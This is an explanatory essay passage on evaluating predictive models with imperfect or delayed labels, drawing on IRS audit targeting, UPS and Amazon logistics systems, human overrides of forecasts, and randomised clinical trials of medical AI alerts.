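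If one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing $500 and another has a 40% chance of owing $20,000, their expected underpayments are $475 and $8,000. A model that predicts whether a taxpayer underpaid would rank the first higher, while one that predicts the amount would rank the second higher. Predicting the amount shifted audits towards high earners and more than tripled the revenue, but nearly a quarter of those audits were of people who had underpaid by little or nothing.

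The choice also depends on what audits cost. Auditing a taxpayer in the top tenth by income costs the IRS up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million and ranked taxpayers by expected return per dollar spent, nearly all the audits went to people on low incomes.

These audits are cheap partly because the IRS conducts many of them by post and treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits of people claiming a tax credit for low earners, in which up to 75% of taxpayers failed the audit because they didn't reply, didn't send enough evidence or never received the letter. A model trained on such results would partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters. This is the same kind of mistake as using cost as a proxy for medical need.

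### Racial disparity in American audits

Elzayn and colleagues found that the choice of what to predict also affects which racial groups face the most audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They compared audit rates between racial groups using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, compared with an overall audit rate of 0.54%. These figures are ranges because the team estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, which predict it imperfectly. To check the assumptions behind the estimates, it matched some of the tax records to other official data in which people had stated their own race.

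Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS audits these claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But even among claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. The disparity remained when Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so larger underpayments didn't explain it.

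The researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. A model designed to find overclaimed credits, the publicly stated aim of the main IRS programme for these claimants, selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, but one designed to find the largest total underpayments selected them at a lower rate. Claimants who underpaid the most tax usually had unreported business income, and most of them were not Black. Black claimants more often broke the rules on which children they could claim for, which led to larger overclaims of credits.

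The IRS would have found more unpaid tax with the same number of audits if it had looked for total underpayment, though each audit would have cost more. This change might not have removed the whole racial disparity, which was larger than the differences in overclaimed credits would imply. Elzayn and colleagues found some evidence that the available data, such as indirect signs of who has custody of a child, predicted overclaims less well for some racial groups than for others.

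### The examiner as a measuring instrument

An audit records only the unpaid tax that the examiner finds. If a taxpayer's true underpayment is u and examiners find a share d of it on average, the average label is d × u. If d were 0.5 for everyone, the average labels would be half the true amounts but would still rank taxpayers correctly. The ranking can be wrong when some methods of evasion are harder to detect than others. Suppose one person hides $10,000 of tax in a foreign account and examiners find 2% of such evasion, while another owes $1,000 because of false deductions and examiners find 80%. Their average labels are $200 and $800, so a model would rank the second person as the better target.

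The IRS tries to correct for tax its examiners miss by comparing them, estimating what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found on each return, and raising the total to match. For 2014–2016, this increased estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress. For sole proprietors, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

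The correction fails where every examiner misses the same thing, just as a majority vote can't remove a mistake shared by a whole profession. It can also overestimate unpaid tax, since the examiner who finds the most may be mistaking legitimate claims for errors. According to the GAO report, the IRS had not investigated why examiners missed so much.

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly audits can mislead about people with the highest incomes. It analyses 105,167 random audits for 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that most income groups had failed to report about 4% to 5% of their income, but they found only 0.6% unreported in the top 0.01%.

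Ordinary audits of the same group suggest that this apparent honesty was misleading. Each year they covered about 17% of the top 0.01% and found $967 million in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of its tax, while the random audits implied less than 0.05%. Chance could explain that difference if the unaudited people had all paid in full, but not if they had evaded as much as the audited people.

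The random audits missed money held abroad. From 2008, the American government pressured foreign banks and offered reduced risk of prosecution to people who came forward, and thousands of taxpayers disclosed foreign accounts. Guyton and colleagues found that 187 people who first reported such accounts between 2009 and 2011 had already been randomly audited. Examiners had flagged fewer than five of them for failing to report an account. Many of these audits took place before examiners routinely checked for foreign accounts, but examiners also flagged fewer than five of the 41 people audited after the checks began.

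Random audits of individuals also missed evasion through private businesses whose profits count as their owners' personal income. Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*, a summary by the researchers, reports that examiners who came across such income audited the business itself in less than 5% of cases. Separate random audits of S corporations, one common type of these businesses, found that about 20% of their net income had gone unreported. The audits of individuals had found that only about 5% of income from S corporations and partnerships was unreported.

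When Guyton and colleagues allowed for both kinds of evasion, the share of unreported income belonging to the top 1% rose from 11.4% to between about 20% and 44%. The range is wide because they had to assume how much evasion remained hidden. They also stress that their criticism applies to the procedures examiners used in those years, not to random audits in general.

The models in the study by Black and colleagues learned from audits of the same kind. A model that predicted every label correctly would have found $29.4 billion, but that total includes only what the examiners found. Predicting amounts directed more audits to high earners, but it couldn't teach a model to recognise offshore accounts that examiners had missed when they recorded returns as clean.

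### Evidence from outside the audit

Reports from third parties are the most systematic way round this problem. If a bank tells the IRS how much interest it paid a customer, a computer can check the customer's return against that figure without an examiner. GAO reports that Americans misreport about 1% of income when employers or others report it and withhold tax, but about 55% when there is little or no outside reporting. This is partly because people are less likely to lie when they know the IRS has a copy. A law that took effect in 2014 extended reporting to many foreign accounts, and Congress has since required it for digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but no third party reports the cash that households pay a plumber.

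Voluntary disclosures and leaked bank records can reveal what audits missed, but both are selective. People who come forward may be those most afraid of being caught, and a leak covers only one institution's customers. The accounts that Guyton and colleagues studied held about 12% of the wealth that Americans were hiding in tax havens in 2007. A model trained on those accounts might learn to recognise that kind of client but miss people who used other banks or methods. Such data are safer for testing a model than for training one. If a model gives low scores to thousands of people who later turn out to have had secret accounts, it is failing to detect that kind of evasion.

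Better examiners can also supply better labels. In an IRS pilot described by GAO, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally handle random audits independently reviewed returns showing more than $30 million of income. The two groups generally identified different potential problems. A model trained on both groups' findings could combine their knowledge and apply it to far more returns than the specialists could read, though it would still miss anything that neither group could detect.

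### Fewer audits to learn from

The IRS is using more AI while conducting fewer random audits. It had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 reported in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most cases, a model produces a risk score or recommendation and an official decides whether to act on it.

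The research programme sampled about 45,000 returns for 2001, 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. AI now helps to choose the sample. For 2021, the IRS grouped returns, partly by how much it might learn from them about new kinds of non-compliance, then drew 1,500 at random from across the population. It chose the other 2,500 because models predicted large underpayments. This mix resembles the compromise that Henderson and colleagues tested, but it leaves few ordinary returns. The sample used to include more than 2,500 people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit and now includes fewer than 500, which makes estimates for that group more than twice as uncertain.

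The IRS is considering adding ordinary audits to make up for the smaller samples. That would bring back the selective labels problem unless the IRS can correct for how officials chose those audits. It has documented how its sampling models work, but in May 2025 it paused work on a process for validating them, according to GAO.

Recent estimates also rely on old audits. Barry Johnson, who set up the current IRS research programme, explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* (2026) that the projection for 2022 used audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, adjusted for later filing patterns. Those audits can't show whether evasion has changed since 2016. The IRS had delayed an update due in autumn 2025.

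Staff cuts in 2025 made the shortage of labels worse. Officials told GAO that with fewer examiners, the IRS would complete fewer audits and so might not have enough results to train new models or update old ones after a change in tax law. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns because there might be nobody left to carry out the audits.

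## Logistics: fast feedback and local knowledge

The IRS may wait years for an audit result, but a delivery firm knows by evening which parcels were late and how far each van drove. Drivers and dispatchers therefore get the quick feedback that skilled judgment requires, though only about the route they chose. A computer can estimate the cost of other routes, and the firm can try one the next day.

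### What a routing system calculates

A routing system takes in the day's stops, the hours when each customer accepts deliveries, and the estimated driving time between every pair of stops. It then searches for a cheap order in which to visit them. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, describe ORION, the system that the American parcel firm UPS built for its drivers. In simplified form, ORION minimises

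driving and service costs + waiting costs + penalties for lateness + penalties for leaving the usual order

Suppose a mile costs $1 and UPS sets the penalty for a late parcel at $15. A 90-mile route with one late parcel then costs $105, so a 100-mile route with none is better. At a penalty of $5, the shorter route would be better. The firm can measure miles and late parcels exactly, but it has to decide how bad lateness is.

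Such a system can outperform a dispatcher through more computation, more data or better coordination, and people often confuse these advantages. Computation helps because a driver can visit even 26 stops in about 4 × 10²⁶ different orders, and a typical UPS driver makes 140 to 160 stops. Searching through possible orders requires no past cases. ORION analysed about 200,000 possibilities, according to Fortune's *The shortest distance between two points* (2014).

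More data improves the estimates used in the search, such as how long it takes to park at a particular hospital. Coordination depends on knowing what is happening in several places at once. A dispatcher who is short of a van may not know that a depot 30 miles away has a spare. Of the three advantages, only the one from data is expertise learned from past cases.

### UPS's ORION

UPS's first version of ORION looked for the cheapest order of stops that met every delivery deadline. Engineers followed its routes in a car and concluded after several months that drivers couldn't use them. The routes changed so much from day to day that drivers had to hunt for packages in the van. Some business deliveries were scheduled near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting parcels from those customers. The maps also showed some customers in the wrong place. ORION's cost calculation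 left these problems out, so the routes weren't as cheap as it estimated.

The second version drew on the drivers' practice. UPS engineers had long arranged the streets in each area into a standard sequence, which drivers roughly followed. A customer might be third in this sequence one day and tenth on another, depending on who else had a delivery. The team used past deliveries to work out the usual range for each customer and added a penalty for going outside it. They also penalized left turns and zigzagging across busy streets.

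In 2008 UPS tried the system on all the routes at a centre in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. Overall results did not improve until the team had corrected the data and maps and trained the staff. UPS later used GPS readings from vans and drivers' handheld computers to fix a map database it had bought. This helped cut the work of preparing one route from an estimated 17 person-days to six.

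ORION cost about $295 million to develop and deploy, and had saved $320 million by December 2015. UPS expected it to save 100 million miles and $300 million to $400 million a year once all 55,000 American drivers were using it. The mileage saving is about seven miles per driver per working day. Fortune reported that one mile a day per driver was worth up to $50 million a year, so seven miles would be worth up to about $350 million, which is consistent with UPS's estimate.

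A UPS finance group outside the project verified the savings. However, the company compared centres before and after they adopted ORION, and it did not choose the centres at random. Each centre also got corrected maps, updated work measurements and training, so the savings are good evidence for the whole programme but don't show how much the search itself contributed.

Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers can do better than ORION, UPS's routing program, which misses things a person would easily notice. For example, a driver who is running early may make an extra stop nearby, as described in Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. Other local knowledge is easier to record, such as the directions to loading docks that UPS later added, according to AJOT's *UPS deploys purpose built navigation for UPS service personnel*.

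### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, which carry shelves of goods to workers or take parcels to the right chute. The robots can block one another, so the best path for one depends on where hundreds of others are going. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes four models trained to predict what the robots would do next, much as a medical event model predicts the next entry in a patient's record.

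The researchers gave the models held-out data from seven days on seven warehouse floors and had them simulate the next 60 seconds.

| What the model represents | Parameters | Training data, in robot-hours | Average position error | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot and its neighbours | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Each robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
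| The floor as an image | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| The floor as a network of locations | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If the true share were 20%, an error of 3.4% would put the model's figure at about 19.3% or 20.7%. The position errors somewhat understate the model's inaccuracy, because the researchers first shifted the timing of each predicted path to fit the real one as closely as possible.

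The two largest models did worse than the one that looked mainly at each robot's neighbours, so size mattered less than how suitably a model represented the floor. Within the two most promising designs, however, larger models learned more from the same amount of data. The researchers extended the trend for the network design and estimated that a model with about a billion parameters should train on 6.6 million recorded episodes of floor activity. This forecast is about how well the model would fit its training data, and a better fit may not make deliveries faster.

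A floor with 1,000 robots running day and night would produce five million robot-hours in about seven months. A person would struggle less with that total than with following all 1,000 robots at once. Much of DeepFleet's potential advantage over a human dispatcher therefore comes from coordination. In practice, the relevant comparison is with older software, since a central system already assigns the robots' tasks.

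In mid-2025 Amazon announced that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, said that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks and avoid congestion, making the company's use of robots 10% more efficient. Neither account explains how Amazon measured the gain. The research paper reports only prediction accuracy and says the team hopes eventually to use DeepFleet for more than simulation.

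### Forecasting demand from many shops

A stocking system combines a forecast of demand with the costs of ordering too much and too little. Suppose a shop loses $8 of profit on each sale it misses and $2 on each item left unsold. It should order enough to have an 8/(8 + 2) = 80% chance of meeting all demand. That order is usually larger than expected sales, so a manager who cuts it to match them will lower profits even with a perfect forecast.

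Pooling data helps most with items that sell slowly. If a shop sells an average of two units of a car part a year, chance typically moves its yearly total by about 1.4 units, or 70% of the average. A thousand such shops sell about 2,000 units a year, and chance moves that total by only about 2%. The pooled figure predicts the average shop's sales very well, but it doesn't show that one shop is next to a taxi garage that uses the part constantly.

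Amazon has built one forecasting model for hundreds of millions of products, adding information such as weather and holidays to past sales. The company says the model contributed to a 10% improvement in long-term national forecasts for sales events and a 20% improvement in regional forecasts. The figures don't separate the benefit of pooling data across products from the benefit of the added information, and Amazon doesn't compare the model with human planners.

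Sales records also have a version of the selective-labels problem. If five customers want an item and the shop has two, the records show two sales. A model trained on those records could estimate demand at two and keep the shelf understocked.

### Why drivers leave the shortest route

In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a contest, the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, to predict the routes that experienced drivers would take. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified to submit a final model. The data included 6,112 routes for training and 3,072 for testing. It also included the stops on each route, the travel times between them and each stop's delivery zone.

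Drivers often departed from the fastest route. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) attributes this to knowledge of local conditions that is hard to put into an optimiser. But some of the drivers' behaviour followed fairly simple patterns. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) reports that machine learning, with only about 6,000 examples to learn from, could not beat an adapted route optimiser. The optimiser ordered the zones first, then the stops within each zone. The researchers also reversed some routes so that stops with more packages came earlier.

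*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) later used the same data to learn readable rules from zones and travel times alone. The rules predicted drivers' routes substantially better than models that learned only the cost of travel between pairs of stops. Like ORION's second version, the method kept the optimiser but changed what counted as a good route.

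The contest's labels recorded drivers' decisions, so they can't show which departures from the fastest route were wise. A driver may finish one zone before starting the next because parking is easier, because the van is loaded that way, or out of habit. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the contest for ignoring the total cost of the route. To learn whether the drivers' routes were better than the fastest ones, Amazon would have had to send drivers out on both kinds of route and compare the results.

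### When workers overrule the system

Several firms have run experiments on workers' freedom to overrule software. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

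A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that letting merchants adjust the demand forecast raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The algorithm still decided how much to stock. This may explain the better result, since merchants could contribute what they knew about demand without having to weigh the costs of over- and understocking. Nobody has directly compared this arrangement with the earlier one, so other differences between the experiments could also be responsible.

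Knowing something the algorithm doesn't is not enough to improve a forecast. Let e be the algorithm's error and h the change that a merchant makes. The variance of the new error is

Var(e) + Var(h) + 2Cov(e, h)

Merchants therefore reduce the error variance only if Cov(e, h) is below −½Var(h). They must tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high, by enough to outweigh the variance their changes add. In the experiment, Var(h) was 2,361.2 and Cov(e, h) was −2,064.8, so the merchants reduced the error variance by 1,768.4 (2,361.2 − 2 × 2,064.8 = −1,768.4).

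The gains were concentrated in high-margin products. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The tenth of products with the highest margins produced 66% of the net benefit, and the next tenth produced another 31%. For some low-margin products, the merchants' changes reduced profits. For growing products, where the algorithm had little history to learn from, the average squared forecast error was 5.98 under automation and 2.35 with the merchants' help. For established products, it was about 2.25 either way.

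The wider evidence on adjustments is mixed. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped, while upward ones were more likely to reduce accuracy. Some overrides seem to be habit. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers constantly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing.

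*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba who pack orders according to an algorithm's instructions. The workers deviated from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. For instance, a worker might see that a stiff item won't bend to fit a box that is big enough according to the algorithm. At other times the instructions were too complicated, or the worker preferred not to follow them exactly.

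Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, workers switched to larger boxes 29.5% of the time under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower under the new one. The model had learned from workers' decisions, but the experiment measured the time it saved as well as its agreement with the workers.

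### Switchback experiments

Alibaba could assign individual orders at random because the way a worker packs one box has little effect on the next. Warehouse robots, however, share a floor. If half of them used new software, they would still get stuck behind the other half, and any congestion they avoided would also help the robots using the old software. In a switchback experiment, the whole floor uses the new software in some periods and the old software in others. The firm chooses which to use in each period at random, so that neither is likely to run on most of the quiet nights.

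Suppose that orders take an average of 60 minutes under the old software and 54 under the new, and that the firm divides a week into 84 two-hour periods. After each switch, the floor needs half an hour to clear the queues from the previous policy, and during that time orders take as long as they did before the switch. If the firm simply alternated the two policies, the old software would average

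0.25 × 54 + 0.75 × 60 = 58.5 minutes

and the new software would average 55.5. The experiment would find a gain of 3 minutes instead of 6. This distortion is called carry-over. With a random sequence, about half the periods follow one with the same policy, so the measured gain would be about 4.5 minutes.

The firm can fix this by ignoring the first half-hour of each period, if it knows how long the queues last. It could also use eight-hour periods, which would raise the measured gain under strict alternation to 5.25 minutes but leave only 21 periods to compare. If period averages have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the standard error of the measured gain is about 1.3 minutes with 84 periods and 2.6 with 21.

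Carry-over can also make a policy look better than it is. If the new software saves time by postponing awkward orders, those orders may be left for the old software to handle in the next period. Counting each order towards the period in which it arrived would reveal some of this distortion. Switchbacks work badly when effects last for weeks, as they do when drivers learn a new route or stock sits on a shelf. Kesavan and colleagues compared groups of products instead.

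### Shocks missing from the records

Large changes in demand can be predictable. UPS's volume often doubles before Christmas, but the rise comes every year, and planners can keep ORION's routes closer to the standard sequence when vans are full. The panic buying at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 was a surprise because retailers' recent sales records contained almost nothing like it.

The advantages of computation, data and coordination hold up differently in a shock. If a bridge collapses, someone can mark it as closed, and a routing system can search for new routes as well as before. A demand forecast has no such simple correction. Consider a basic method that updates each day's forecast by

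new forecast = a × latest sales + (1 − a) × old forecast

If demand jumps from 100 units a day to 300 and *a* is 0.1, the forecast will reach only about 204 after a week. If *a* is 0.5, it will reach about 298, but in normal times it will overreact to every busy day. If the shop has only 120 units a day to sell, the records will show sales of 120, and the forecast will never rise above that.

Central coordination can move stock from places with too much to places with too little. But if all the warehouses rely on the same forecasting model, they may all run short at once, whereas managers forecasting separately would probably make somewhat different mistakes.

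Neither managers nor the model have experience with an unprecedented shock, but managers may know its cause. A manager who hears that a port is closing can order before the effect appears in the sales data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers' overrides can improve forecasts when past data are limited or uncertainty is high. Overrides can also do harm when managers face pressure from stakeholders or have the wrong incentives. In a shortage, that pressure will probably be to order more, and in the studies Goodwin and De Baets analysed, upward changes made forecasts worse more often than downward changes did.

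Fast feedback helps a firm recover from a shock because the firm can see within days whether a new forecast is working. It helps much less in judging who handles shocks best. A thousand shops may report results from the same panic, but they all faced one event, and a manager who correctly guessed that it would last three weeks may have been lucky.

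## Testing a model against later events

A shop finds out within days whether its demand forecast was right, but a hospital that predicts sudden deaths has to wait a year. Asking cardiologists in the meantime whether the predictions look sensible won't work if the model has learned something they don't know. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines a model that detects cancers on scans where no human can see anything. If it were scored against radiologists' readings, it would look less accurate than the radiologists. Later diagnoses would show that it was right, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would check.

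Suppose a model flags 200 scans that a panel of radiologists considers clear, and 30 of those patients are diagnosed with cancer within two years, compared with 2 in 200 patients whom neither the model nor the panel flagged. If the hospital looked equally hard for cancer in both groups, the model has picked up something the panel missed, even if nobody can say what. If only the flagged patients get extra scans, doctors will find more cancer among them partly because they looked harder.

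### From old records to live cases

The easiest test uses held-out data from the same records as the training data. It shows whether a model has memorised its examples, but it doesn't reveal faults in the records themselves, such as a label that measures cost instead of illness. The results also become less reliable if developers reuse the same held-out data too often.

Researchers can prevent this by freezing the model and scoring it once on untouched data, as the Swedish ECG team did with its lockbox. But those data still come from the same hospitals and years, and researchers can still make choices after seeing the results. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, defined their high-risk group as the largest one whose rate of sudden death was reliably above 4.9%, the median in the control groups of earlier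 defibrillator trials. They seem to have set the group's boundary using the lockbox results, so its 7.0% rate may be slightly too high.

External validation shows when a model relies on one institution's habits or equipment. It can also show that a model ranks people well but gives the wrong probabilities. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely as Swedish ones to have a dangerous heart rhythm on record, so an American hospital would have to recalibrate the model before using it to predict those rhythms. The results for the Swedish cut-off are more encouraging in the published paper, where it flagged 3.4% of American ECGs, than in the earlier version in the review file, where it flagged 22.6%. In the published paper, 25.7% of those flagged had a dangerous rhythm within a year.

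These tests all use old records, and live data can differ from them. In silent running, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the predictions from staff. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live cases, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had shifted. After they dealt with these problems, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

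Silent running also shows what happens to patients when nobody acts on the predictions, which is hard to observe after the model goes into use. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers stored a model's predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months where clinicians couldn't see them, then compared the predictions with how long the children stayed. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, no formal guidance exists on how to run such a test.

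A randomised trial is needed to show whether acting on a prediction helps, because silent running can't. In such a trial, chance decides which patients, doctors or clinics get the predictions. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge a medical model this way, by its effect on patients. A trial can reveal that doctors ignore the predictions, already know what the model predicts, or have no treatment that works. But it tests only one version of a model, in particular hospitals, for a limited time.

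### Scoring a probability

The AUC doesn't measure how accurate the probabilities are, so a test also needs the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is the result, 1 or 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Suppose that 7 of 100 people die within a year. If the forecast for each of them was 7%, the Brier score is

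(7 × 0.93² + 93 × 0.07²) / 100 = 0.0651

The table compares this with two other forecasts, and with a score that uses the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square.

| Forecast for everyone | Brier score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0700 | 0.070 |
| 7% | 0.0651 | 0.130 |
| 20% | 0.0820 | 0.242 |

The Brier score is lowest for the correct forecast, whereas the average distance between forecast and outcome is lowest for a forecast of zero. A developer who used the average distance would therefore favour a model that predicted no risk for anyone.

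When an event is rare, even a useful model barely changes the Brier score. About 0.6% of the Swedish ECGs preceded a sudden death within a year. A forecast of 0.6% for everyone would score 0.00596. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 7% to the riskiest 2.2% and 0.46% to the rest would score 0.00587, an improvement of only 1.5%. The event rate in the flagged group is therefore worth reporting as well. When a referee asked for Brier scores, the ECG team added them along with several other measures, according to the *Peer Review File*.

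### How many people a test needs

Suppose that researchers want to confirm in new patients that the ECG model's high-risk group dies suddenly more often than patients with a low LVEF (7.0% a year compared with 4.6%). For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the sample-size formula given earlier requires this many people in each group:

7.85 × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.046 × 0.954) / 0.024² ≈ 1,485

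The model flags 2.2% of people, so researchers would have to screen about 67,500 people to find 1,485 who are flagged (1,485 / 0.022), and then follow those 1,485 for a year. With half as many people, they would detect the difference only about half the time. The lockbox contained over 113,000 ECGs from 35,417 patients without defibrillators, but researchers learn much less from several ECGs of one person than from the same number from different people.

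If defibrillators halved the rate in the high-risk group from 7% to 3.5%, a trial of treatment would need about 630 people with a defibrillator and 630 without, according to the formula. Researchers would have to screen about 58,000 people to find those 1,260.

The trial would need far fewer people if researchers ran the model on everyone first and randomised only those it flagged. If they instead randomised everyone who had an ECG and gave defibrillators only to those flagged in one half, the other 98% of patients would get the same care in both halves, so the overall death rate would fall only from 0.6% to about 0.52%. Detecting that difference would take about 148,000 people in each half.

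Randomising whole clinics also means a trial needs more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another and share doctors. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* calculates that a trial with 22,641 patients was statistically equivalent to one with 12,216 patients randomised individually.

### Trials in which a prediction changed care

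That trial, which Yao and colleagues published in 2021, tested a model that looks for signs of a low LVEF in ordinary ECGs. When the model flagged a patient, the doctor received an email suggesting an ultrasound. Doctors who neither ordered one nor gave a reason got a reminder, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. The table compares the 2021 trial's result with those of three later trials.

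| Model and setting | Patients or admissions | Outcome | With predictions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG model, American primary care (2021) | 22,641 | New diagnosis of low LVEF | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| ECG model, Taiwanese wards (2025) | 13,631 | New diagnosis of low LVEF | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| ECG model, Taiwanese hospitals (2024) | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Nursing-records model, American hospitals (2025) | About 60,000 | Death in hospital | 0.55% | 0.95% |

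The first two trials produced the extra diagnoses in different ways. The American doctors did about as many ultrasounds as before but directed them towards flagged patients. In the ward trial, the alerts mainly led doctors to consult a cardiologist (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*). *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither trial was designed to show that patients were better off.

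The third trial, which Lin and colleagues reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), did measure deaths. They randomised the patients of 39 physicians. For patients in one group, the physician received a report from the model and a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Roughly 55 fewer patients died in that group. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the benefit was mainly among patients whose ECGs the model had rated high-risk. Their death rate was 31% lower with the alerts (uncertainty range 10% to 47%). If the warnings caused the benefit, it should appear in these patients. The trial did not establish which of the doctors' responses helped, and doctors at another hospital might respond differently.

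The nursing model, called CONCERN, learned from how often and when nurses check their patients. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and that deaths fell by one for every 250 patients. Like the first Epic sepsis model, CONCERN reflects what staff already suspect, but *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, explains that it shows the nurses' concern to the whole care team. A model can evidently save lives by passing on what some practitioners know to others, even if its output contains nothing beyond what the practitioners it learned from already knew.

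Other trials found no benefit. An early one, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, used a validated model to predict which of 571 patients would get worse. It sent alerts to a response team for half of them and hid the alerts for the rest. About 18% of each group ended up in intensive care. In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a model that searched medical records for signs of dementia didn't increase diagnoses on its own (10.3%, compared with 12.4% under usual care), but combining it with a patient questionnaire raised them to 15.4%. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Takeaway*, reports that AI decision support was no better than standard care in Kenyan primary care.

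The largest null result came from a British trial of a stethoscope with built-in AI, reported in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 205 general practices, with about 1.55 million patients, to use the device or not. Practices with the device diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The practices with the device had 701,933 patients but used it in only 12,725 examinations, fewer than 2 for every 100 patients, so even a perfect device could hardly have changed the overall rate.

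Some press coverage, such as Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026), gave a different impression by leading with the higher detection rates when doctors used the device as intended. But doctors chose when to use it, and may have done so when they already suspected a heart problem. The randomised comparison avoids this bias by counting every patient in the practices that received the stethoscope, whether or not anyone used it.

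*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has the same flaw that made a useless drug look effective in the earlier example. It compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with those whom they didn't. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group (1.06% compared with 2.07%). But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, could have been counted in the second group.

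Pooling the trials hasn't settled whether warnings of this kind save lives. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated that alerts from predictive models multiplied the odds of death by 1.22, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 2.31. The estimate excluded CONCERN because CONCERN included intensive care units. The published record may also be too favourable. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 randomised trials of AI tools in which 77% favoured the AI, but only about 21% had a low risk of bias.

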